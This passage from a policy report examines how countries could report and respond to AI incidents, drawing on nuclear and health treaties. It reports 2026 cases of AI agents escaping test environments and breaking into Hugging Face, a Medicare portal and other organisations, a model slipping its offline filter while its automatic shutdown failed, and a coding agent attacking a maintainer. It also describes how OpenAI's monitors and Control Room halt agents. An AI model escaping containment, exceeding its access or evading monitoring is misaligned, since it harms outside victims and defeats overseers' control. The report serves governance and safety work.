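A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. If it answers yes to fewer, it does not notify "at this stage" but must reassess when it learns more. WHO lists four diseases for which a single case is alarming enough to require notification without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. Countries also apply the questions to events of unknown cause.

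A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to notify WHO, according to PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. The duty applies whether the source is biological, chemical or radioactive. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* also lets officials discuss a strongly suspected case of a listed disease with WHO before a laboratory confirms it.

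After a country notifies WHO of an event, the head of WHO decides separately whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern". This separation makes a warning easier to send, since the country that sends it is not announcing a crisis. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) adopted amendments that added a graver category, the "pandemic emergency", and kept the 24-hour rule. Opinio Juris' *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) notes that they also changed the Annex 2 chart. The amendments have been in force since September 2025, according to WHO (2025).

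A weakness of the test is that "serious" and "significant" are matters of judgement, and the country that judges them stands to lose trade and tourists.

A similar test would have worked fairly well on the AI incidents of 2026. By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had done something highly unusual and that they could have reached systems in any country through the internet, so the answer to two of the questions would have been yes, even though the damage was modest. The Medicare breach was unusual and had already crossed a border. The visa applications were also unusual, but they did little harm and were unlikely to spread, so no foreign government would have needed to be told. The question about unusual events would become less useful over time, because an agent that breaks out of a test is already less surprising than it was in June 2026 but may be no less dangerous.

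### Eight criteria for AI incidents

The most detailed attempt to build such a test for AI comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They compared rules from health, finance, aviation, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, considered 27 possible factors, and arranged the ones they kept into eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. AI causation: Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
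2. Scope: Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. Harm: What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
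6. Spread across borders: Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Irreversible harm across borders: Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means no international response is needed. An incident that meets criterion 3 escalates at once, even if nobody has been harmed. Other incidents normally escalate only if they cause severe harm and spread across borders. Near misses lead to an alert, as do incidents that matter across borders but are not severe.

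The order of the criteria matters because some change the input to later ones. Pattern detection comes before the harm assessment so that many small harms can add up to a severe one. An incident without a confirmed role for AI never reaches the later criteria. A strict filter is risky at that point because, as Truby warns, proof of AI's role may come late or never. The confidence levels in criterion 1 help only if the assessor is willing to pass incidents in which AI's role is only suspected.

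Gomez and colleagues left out intent because responders rarely know it early on and it isn't a criterion in the health regulations either. They also rejected novelty as a separate criterion, although it is one in the health test.

They tried the framework on ten cases, some of them clusters of related events:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
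| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of real people, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses | Alert |
| Chatbot conversations harmed users' mental health across several providers | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
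| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell authorities about violent conversations before a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

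The framework worked best on incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and an obvious role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. The fake images and the psychological harm were much harder to assess. Each image or conversation was too minor to count on its own, and nobody could tell whether the harm linked to a single conversation would have happened without AI. Both cases were escalated only after the assessors grouped the events together.

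Even then, the severity scale did not fit the two cases well. Neither matched its written description of Level 4 for any one kind of harm. Each scored Level 3 on several kinds at once, and the scale had no rule for combining them. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless count both as passing the severity test in aggregate. The assessors presumably relied on their own judgement where the scale fell short, so another team might well have recorded two alerts.

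The test provides less evidence about accidents than the number of cases suggests. All five escalations were due to deliberate misuse or slow harm, and the last two cases in the table overlap because both include the same entry in a public incident database. The exposed database and the coding agent are the closest to accidents, and both ended as alerts. The coding agent result is puzzling because Gomez and colleagues chose that case to represent loss of control, which is supposed to escalate immediately. The same people designed the framework and applied it. Their assessments are as of April 2026, before the summer's break-ins, and they acknowledge that other assessors could reach different answers.

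### Why existing rules miss cases

Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to problems with data, definitions and thresholds. A threshold can work only if somebody holds the relevant data and there are agreed definitions for sorting them. For example, if no scale has a category for emotional dependence on a chatbot, nobody can score it, and a threshold based on scores will miss it. They attribute missed cases to four features of existing laws, mainly the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

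If a report requires confirmed harm, the theft of a model's weights can go unreported. Gomez and colleagues would drop that requirement when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results, as with stolen weights. This is their strongest argument for an accident-response body, because a warning should arrive before the harm.

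Another flaw is that the laws treat each incident separately. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, known as DORA, instead require firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause. An AI version would be harder to run because related incidents may involve several competing developers. In a summary of *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

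Some thresholds are also impractical to test. To decide whether an incident breached EU duties on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list those duties and work out what a breach of each looks like in its own data. California's casualty and damage figures are clear but very high. DORA's thresholds fall somewhere in between, and include 100,000 affected customers, 24 hours of disruption, two affected member states and €100,000 in losses. A duty officer could check most of these within a day, and a similar list for AI would be much easier to apply than either law.

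The last problem is that the laws are written for separate events, whereas some harms are continuous. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Treating that number as an incident would create a permanent alert, but excluding it would mean nobody is notified. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal rate and reporting unusual changes, as banks do with fraud. This is sensible, though it would require years of comparable data from several developers, and a health agency would be better suited to run it than an emergency desk.

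### What an AI scale could measure

INES works because radioactive releases can be measured in a common unit. Its designers chose iodine-131 as that unit somewhat arbitrarily, but they based the conversion rates for other substances on the doses that people would receive. Nobody has a comparable way to convert between AI harms such as a stolen password, an hour without power in a hospital and a false tip to the police.

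The AI severity scales proposed so far differ mainly in whose losses they count. The *GenAI Incident Severity Matrix*, a tool for companies' security teams, scores an incident from 1 to 4 on AI functions, data integrity, availability, reputation and repair effort. These scores help a company allocate staff, but a foreign government has little reason to care about the company's reputation. Gomez and colleagues' five-level scale counts harm to society instead. In their guidance on control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA suggest that severity depends on what the agent did without instruction and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company. They ask developers to set up severity scoring but leave the scores to future work.

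An AI incident scale for other countries to use could replace radioactivity with five measures: systems affected, reversibility, spread, autonomy and safeguards lost. The table shows how the Hugging Face breach might be graded on each, from 1 to 5. The grades are illustrative, and no official body uses these levels.

| Measure | From Level 1 to Level 5 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Under 10 computers, then tens, hundreds, thousands, and 10,000 or more | 2 | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers |
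| Reversibility | From full repair within a day to permanent harm to society | 2 | Hugging Face could replace credentials, but agents had copied private code and data |
| Spread | Developer only, one outside organisation, several, several countries, unstoppable copying | 3 | Agents also used accounts on four other services |
| Autonomy | From one unapproved action to agents that survive without their developer | 4 | Hundreds of agents coordinated, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers |
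| Safeguards lost | From one of many to all, including the victim's | 4 | OpenAI's isolation failed and its staff misjudged alerts; Hugging Face's defences worked |

Under the INES rule that the highest result counts, the breach is at Level 4. The number of computers alone would put it at Level 2. If each level is ten times as severe as the one below, the choice of measure changes the severity a hundredfold. Copying the INES cap would put the breach at Level 3, because autonomy and lost safeguards describe how dangerous an event was rather than how much harm it did, and the cap would limit both to Level 3.

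That cap arguably should not apply to AI. A failed valve usually threatens one reactor, although INES allows a higher rating for faults with a common cause. A model that has learned to evade its monitoring may be running for thousands of customers in dozens of countries. A near miss at its developer therefore matters much more to those countries than most nuclear near misses matter to a neighbouring state.

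The overall grade would still be a poor trigger for warning other countries, because only the measure of spread depends much on whether an incident crosses borders. If one of the four other services were based in Canada, spread would rise to Level 4 and Canada would have good reason to want a warning, but the overall grade under the INES rule would stay the same. In July, it would have been more useful to ask whether the agents had reached, or could reach, systems outside the company, and whether their developer could stop them.

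Incidents can also be hard to grade early on. When OpenAI found on 5 July that somebody had taken over an internal server, it could have justified Level 1 for systems and spread, and perhaps Level 3 for safeguards. It could honestly have given a provisional grade of "at least Level 3", as was done at Fukushima. Hugging Face would have had more trouble on 16 July. It could count its own affected servers, but it could not grade the agents' autonomy or the safeguards lost at a company it had not yet identified. INES might not even have applied, because it excludes malicious acts and Hugging Face could not yet rule one out.

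## Who must report an incident, to whom and how fast

The nuclear-accident treaty makes governments responsible for warning one another. They can do so because each nuclear plant is licensed, and the regulator requires the operator to notify it when something goes wrong. AI rules put the duty on companies instead. A developer may have to report an incident to an office in Brussels or Sacramento, but no treaty written for AI requires governments to pass the report on to other countries.

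The European Union partly closes this gap for its members, since one report to the AI Office reaches an authority that acts for 27 countries, but California and Australia have no similar arrangement with each other.

### Where the time goes

A warning can be delayed at three stages: when someone detects the incident, when the developer reports it to an authority, and when the authority relays the warning to others who need it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the false murder tip in Philadelphia to show that the timing of these stages differs.

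Detection took far longer than reporting in that case. Anthropic warned the police 81 days after the tip. The company took nine to eleven weeks to find the tip and another week or two to report it, so a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have saved perhaps a week. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip.

Relaying the warning was easy because only one police department was involved. If the model had sent tips to forty police forces in ten countries, somebody would have had to find the right office in each.

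The nuclear treaty deals mainly with relaying warnings, and AI laws mainly with reporting. Neither does much about detecting incidents, which is a smaller problem at a nuclear plant because control-room instruments raise the alarm. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there are too many records for people to read.

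The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA asks companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. This could speed up detection when a victim notices first, as Hugging Face did.

It can also be unclear when a developer has discovered an incident. OpenAI had its first alert on 27 June but did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. If the reporting deadline had run from the alert, OpenAI would have had to report scanning it could not yet explain. Bringing in the deadline only once OpenAI had made the link would have allowed three weeks of silence. The nuclear treaty asks for a bare warning first and details later, which would make reporting from the first alert much less of a burden.

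### Recipients and deadlines

The table compares the main rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU code's two shortest deadlines, and Fischer and Presta give the deadlines in the state laws.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Binding |
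| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since January 2026 |
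| New York and Illinois | State authorities | 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| US guidance on control incidents | Affected parties, federal agencies and the public | No binding deadline | Voluntary |
| White House task force's demand | Affected parties and the public, with reports to the government | "Immediately" | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty |

These deadlines are long by nuclear standards. An American nuclear plant must call its regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the public internet into Hugging Face, so a company that took all five days allowed for reporting a cybersecurity breach could do so after the damage was done.

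An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would require a report within 24 hours of an incident's discovery. Before releasing a frontier system, its developer would write a "national security case", and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The government agency that received the report could then coordinate emergency containment. Developers could identify incidents quickly because they would be checking events against their own claims. But they would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, and a case written for a model's release might not cover a test like the one OpenAI was running.

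So far, the definitions of a reportable incident have mattered more than the deadlines, because a 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that a company has to report. Fischer and Presta find that no escape has clearly met the definition that the three states share.

None of the laws in the table requires the developer to warn the victim. Data-protection law may require a warning if personal information leaks, but it would not have helped Services Australia, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen any. Only the voluntary guidance and the White House demand mention affected parties. In incidents like those of 2026, the victim is usually the one who can replace a password or delete a false tip, so a duty to warn victims is probably the most useful one lawmakers could add.

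Some victims may soon have to report incidents themselves. Under a US rule for critical infrastructure, operators would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed that September date and was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It would at least produce a report from a power company attacked by an AI agent, even if the agent's developer had noticed nothing.

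### The federal process in Washington

Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires American companies to report an escape. The federal government has instead relied on a pledge and a demand, and it has yet to build its reporting system.

The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, committing to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on it.

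The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications in October. In its full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, the task force mentions a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the accord, and tells companies to honour their "obligations", but it cites no statute. A voluntary pledge is a weak basis for a duty, though companies that sell to the federal government have good reasons not to challenge the demand.

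The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The charter started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, is responsible for building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). According to Stan, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the system may well depend on companies' consent.

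NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day. Hoefer notes that it creates separate channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with the three agencies. NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices. A developer in California could soon have to choose among Michael's system, three federal agencies and a state office, or report to all of them. The nuclear regime avoids this by having each country name one point of contact.

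CISA already collects reports of cyberattacks on infrastructure but has no place on the White House's AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

On 12 November the task force was still discussing how infrastructure companies could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Congress could settle the matter by creating a reporting duty, which Thallam considers plausible in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026). Thallam blames the summer's escapes on faults in test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. If that is right, reports would be especially useful, because other developers could fix the same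 faults.

### The first test of European enforcement

The EU has a binding reporting duty and an AI Office that can enforce it, and the 2026 incidents are the first test of that enforcement. The office sent requests for information about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the three outside organisations that Anthropic's models entered. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

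On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One subject is whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, so the office is asking what causes escapes as well as whether anyone reported them.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding requested information or giving misleading answers. The IAEA had no comparable power when it asked governments about the ruthenium release in 2017. But the Commission can fine only companies the Act covers, and it cannot compel the United States or China to answer.

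The Act may not cover research and testing, which could also limit enforcement. If a developer refused to answer the Commission on those grounds and a court agreed, the EU's reporting duty would not cover the activity behind most of the known escapes. The Commission will get its information if the companies answer, but the legal question will stay open.

### Why developers and governments keep quiet

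Liability is the most obvious reason for a company to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those facts help other developers prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case. In its October statement, the task force increased this worry by telling companies both to report immediately and to "fully cooperate" with law enforcement.

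The risk of prosecution may be smaller than it looks, because the main US hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta doubt that prosecutors could identify a responsible party when an AI agent acted on its own. A victim could still sue for negligence, and a report showing that staff had dismissed an early alert would be strong evidence.

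Companies also have secrets to protect. To explain an escape, a developer may have to describe an unreleased model, its test methods and its internal network, all of which would interest competitors. Some details are also dangerous to publish, because an attacker could use a precise account of how an agent broke out, particularly if the victim had not yet fixed the flaw.

Rivalry makes this worse, since a company that searches its records carefully and reports what it finds will look less safe than one that doesn't search. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within weeks of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, which is some evidence that companies won't always stay silent. Once one developer had disclosed an incident, its competitors perhaps had more to fear from being caught hiding their own than from reporting them.

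Governments have similar motives for staying silent. A state that hosts a leading developer may not want to embarrass it or reveal what its models can do, and a state that warns a rival about an unfixed flaw also shows the rival where to attack. A government would be even more likely to say nothing if the agent belonged to a military programme, as Russia's conduct after the Nyonoksa explosion suggests.

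### Confidential reports and protected staff

The simplest remedy is to keep the first report confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials can share them with other parts of government. A company can then warn the state before finding a fix, and publish later.

Developers can also exchange lessons privately. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes "information sharing", a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from "incident reporting", a formal notice to a designated authority. Private exchange suits companies because they control what they reveal, but it is a poor substitute for a report because a victim outside the group hears nothing.

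Confidentiality doesn't help if a company decides not to report an incident at all, and its own staff may be the only people who know about it. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger, and requires the developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026.

SB 53's protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly covers warnings about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August would have had trouble fitting the case into either category of warning. Extending the protection to anyone who reports a control incident affecting outsiders would cover that engineer.

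### Safe harbour and its limits

A safe harbour is a rule that limits how a candid report can be used against whoever files it. Under the mild version in the EU Code of Practice, filing a report does not count as a confession, but the facts in it can still be used against the company. A stronger rule would bar regulators from basing a penalty on the report, or bar courts from admitting it as evidence.

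A US law already protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack with the government, but it was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Even if Congress renews the law, it would suit Hugging Face better than OpenAI, because it was designed for companies defending themselves. The task force's November discussion also concerned infrastructure companies under attack. Developers whose own agents cause the damage have much more to fear from a candid report.

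Many people will find it hard to accept that these developers should be protected too. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff misjudged several alerts. If a company could protect such facts by putting them in a report, careless developers would benefit most, and their victims would be worse off.

The usual reply is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Under the 2022 US law on infrastructure incidents, a court cannot admit the report as evidence, but a plaintiff can still obtain the logs, emails and test records behind it. American aviation rules limit protection differently. Pilots who promptly report an unintended violation to a confidential system run by NASA can avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or had an accident.

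This answers most of the objection, but a plaintiff who cannot read the report may not know which logs to ask for, and with AI the developer holds nearly all of them. The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for near misses, where nobody has a claim to lose, and for the short first warning, and much weaker for a full account of an incident that harmed somebody. A sensible rule would also withhold protection from a company that reported late, left out important facts or failed to tell the victim.

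It is hard to know how much more reporting this would produce. Developers disclosed a good deal in 2026 without such protection. OpenAI said it delayed over the Medicare portal because it wanted to finish its investigation, and a safe harbour alone would not have changed that.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these remedies makes one government warn another. The most developed proposal for warnings between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is in Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at IAPS, a think tank. They want a small, formal channel through which the two countries could tell each other about urgent AI incidents. The channel would be voluntary and would carry only factual, technical information.

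Suitable subjects include malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, theft by third parties, and unintended effects across borders. Karson and Koh would exclude intelligence, arguments over blame, wider disputes about AI policy, and slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. A government that believed the other had attacked it deliberately would have to use a different route.

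Civilian agencies would run the channel, because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. The United States could use the State Department, with technical help from the NIST centre that tests frontier models. China could pair its foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would also exchange routine messages so that the channel worked when they needed it.

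Existing hotlines have a poor record. One defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The people at either end of these lines also lack the expertise to judge an AI incident.

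Karson and Koh think an agreement is feasible because both governments now see a danger to themselves. They point to the Trump administration's greater concern about frontier models after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, and to Xi Jinping's warnings about losing control of technology. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues add that official Chinese guidelines already sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. If both sides expect to benefit, China has less reason to demand concessions for taking part. Karson and Koh consider such demands a key American worry. The channel would also be cheap and would not oblige either side to reveal anything.

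That last feature makes the channel easier to agree on but less reliable, because neither government would have to use it after an embarrassing accident. The old hotlines did not keep working during political crises, despite shared fear. Karson and Koh also concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. The US government cannot warn the Chinese government about an escape that the developer has not reported.

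The ban on discussing blame could also cause trouble. When an unknown agent is attacking computers in several countries, the most useful fact is who developed it, because the developer may be able to shut it down. The channel would need to let a government say that an agent is its own without inviting an argument about fault.

Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. None of the break-ins of 2026 would clearly have qualified, although officials could have mentioned them in routine exchanges. The channel would also have been bilateral, so it would not have helped Australia, at least until the two governments chose to admit other countries.

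No such channel existed when Karson and Koh wrote, after Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026. China's foreign ministry had announced that China and the US would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Karson and Koh suggest attaching the channel to the dialogue, but in the announcements they describe, neither country promised to warn the other of an accident.

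## Who would respond and what they could do

A government warned of an AI incident still needs someone who can act on the warning. Help after a nuclear accident is mostly physical, and the Assistance Convention set the terms for it in advance. When software causes the incident, its developer may be able to stop it remotely, even from another continent, in which case a foreign team could add little.

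Victims of an AI incident often need information first. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents had entered its servers, and Services Australia needed to know about the flaw in its portal. OpenAI had this information in its records.

Victims may also need skilled labour. If an AI agent scrambles a hospital's records, the hospital could need engineers for weeks, and a small country may have few to spare. This help most resembles what governments offer through RANET, the IAEA's register of teams they will send abroad. But security firms already sell it, as CrowdStrike did to OpenAI, so an international scheme would mainly serve victims who cannot pay or whose governments distrust foreign firms.

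### Actions and the authority behind them

| Action | Who can take it | Authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model or one of its jobs | Developer | Control of its own systems | Copies and programs elsewhere keep running |
| Suspend a customer's agents | Developer, or a company that resells the model | Terms of service | The customer can switch to another model |
| Cut off computing power | Cloud provider | Terms of service or a court order | The provider must know which account to close |
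| Close access, change passwords, restore data | Victim | Control of its own systems | The victim must know that something has happened |
| Order a halt or seize a server | Governments, courts, police | National law | The power usually ends at the border |
| Pass on warnings and arrange help | Emergency teams, an international centre | Consent | Nobody has to comply |

Private companies can take most of these actions without anyone's permission. This makes the response fast when they cooperate, but leaves a government with few good options when a developer refuses or cannot be reached.

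A cloud provider is the obvious fallback, because many agents run on rented computers. The provider can usually see how much computing power a customer uses, but not what the customer's models are doing with it. Unless someone tells it which account to close, it might have to disconnect an entire developer, along with every hospital and bank that relies on the developer's models.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power fits incident response fairly well, but the procedure suits a product that officials have had time to study, and it may not apply to a model still in testing. American officials would probably have to adapt powers written for other purposes, such as export controls.

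Police can sometimes delete software from other people's computers without asking the owners first. In 2021 a court let the FBI do this to remove back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. The same method could remove programs that a runaway agent had left behind, but only on servers in the United States.

Chatham House wants governments to write emergency powers for AI before they need them. The powers would take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open communication channels with other countries, all subject to judicial limits. An automatic trigger would save time, but someone would still have to decide whether the conditions were met, using the same poor early information that makes incidents hard to grade.

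### How a developer stops a model

OpenAI has published figures for how fast it can stop its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. Training now takes place offline, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development: training cut off from the internet, stopping within 35 seconds").

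A central system called Control Room handles the halts in research. It works because an agent has to run its model again for every new step. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys its 'Control Room' system") describes how a halt happens. A monitoring model reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the agent's model, the software that runs that model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

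Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. One fault could therefore interrupt all of the company's frontier research, but without this default, an agent could break Control Room to avoid being stopped. Control Room does not cover the models that customers use, which OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and an accident on 20 September had already shown that the earlier steps can take much longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that a research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The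 automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI already had a rule that should have ended the run sooner. It had tightened its monitoring on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Staff now have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm, and otherwise must halt the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The rule would probably have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, because the scanning that staff traced to their agents on 27 June was real. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires, so a smaller developer might well decide to do without it.

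Successfully halting an agent may not end the incident. A program that the agent has installed on somebody else's server keeps running after the agent stops, and it could query another company's model for further instructions.

A pause in training is a slower measure, meant to prevent the next accident. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). From 20 September to 1 October it paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use with tools. It decided not to resume training the model that had got out. OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting, which required it to validate its fixes and then try to defeat them. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce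 structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

Developers that slow down together may face legal risk. Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A formal government request to slow down might give companies some protection, which is a modest argument for letting a public body make one.

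### When nobody can switch the model off

None of these halts works on a model with open weights, because whoever downloads a copy controls it. The developer can take down the original file or publish a safer version, but the old copies still work.

Once a closed model has been stolen, or an agent has copied it to an outside computer, its developer is in much the same position as the developer of an open model. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tell companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights.

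Some partial measures remain. The largest open models need servers with several specialised chips. Many users rent these servers, so a cloud provider that learns of an attack can close the attacker's account. Police can seize a machine if they find it. Each measure stops only one copy at a time, and both may fail against a small model on a private computer.

Responders then have to rely on defending the likely targets. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools attackers use to direct AI agents. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) lists Artex, PentAGI and HexStrike among them. CISA found that the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes, but that attackers still use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses.

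An organisation that fixes its known flaws is safer whichever model an attacker uses. The alert is about malicious use in general, but this advice matters most when the model has open weights, because the defender cannot ask a developer to shut it down. An accident-response body could not promise that such an attack would end, but it could quickly share the details so that organisations not yet hit could fix the same flaw.

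### The candidates compared

| Responder | Skills | Access | Legal power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institutes | Testing models | By agreement with developers | Usually little | An international network without China |
| Computer emergency response teams | Break-ins, repairs and warnings | When a victim invites them | Usually little | Contacts in many countries |
| Intelligence agencies | Tracing activity across foreign networks | Often secret | Broad, depending on the country | Wide, but rivals distrust them |
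| An international centre | Coordination, with borrowed specialists | Whatever states and companies provide | None unless states grant it | Potentially every country |

Chatham House favours the AI institutes as technical authorities because they already test models together and have agreements with the leading developers. It proposes giving them a formal role in crises and placing their staff closer to political leaders. But testing a model over several weeks is quite different from answering a call at night and helping a stranger repair a network.

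Computer emergency response teams do that work routinely, but most have never had to explain why a frontier model behaved as it did. The emergency team should probably take the call and bring in an AI institute when it needs one. Intelligence agencies may be better than either at tracing an unknown agent, but the Chinese government would have good reason to distrust a warning from the NSA.

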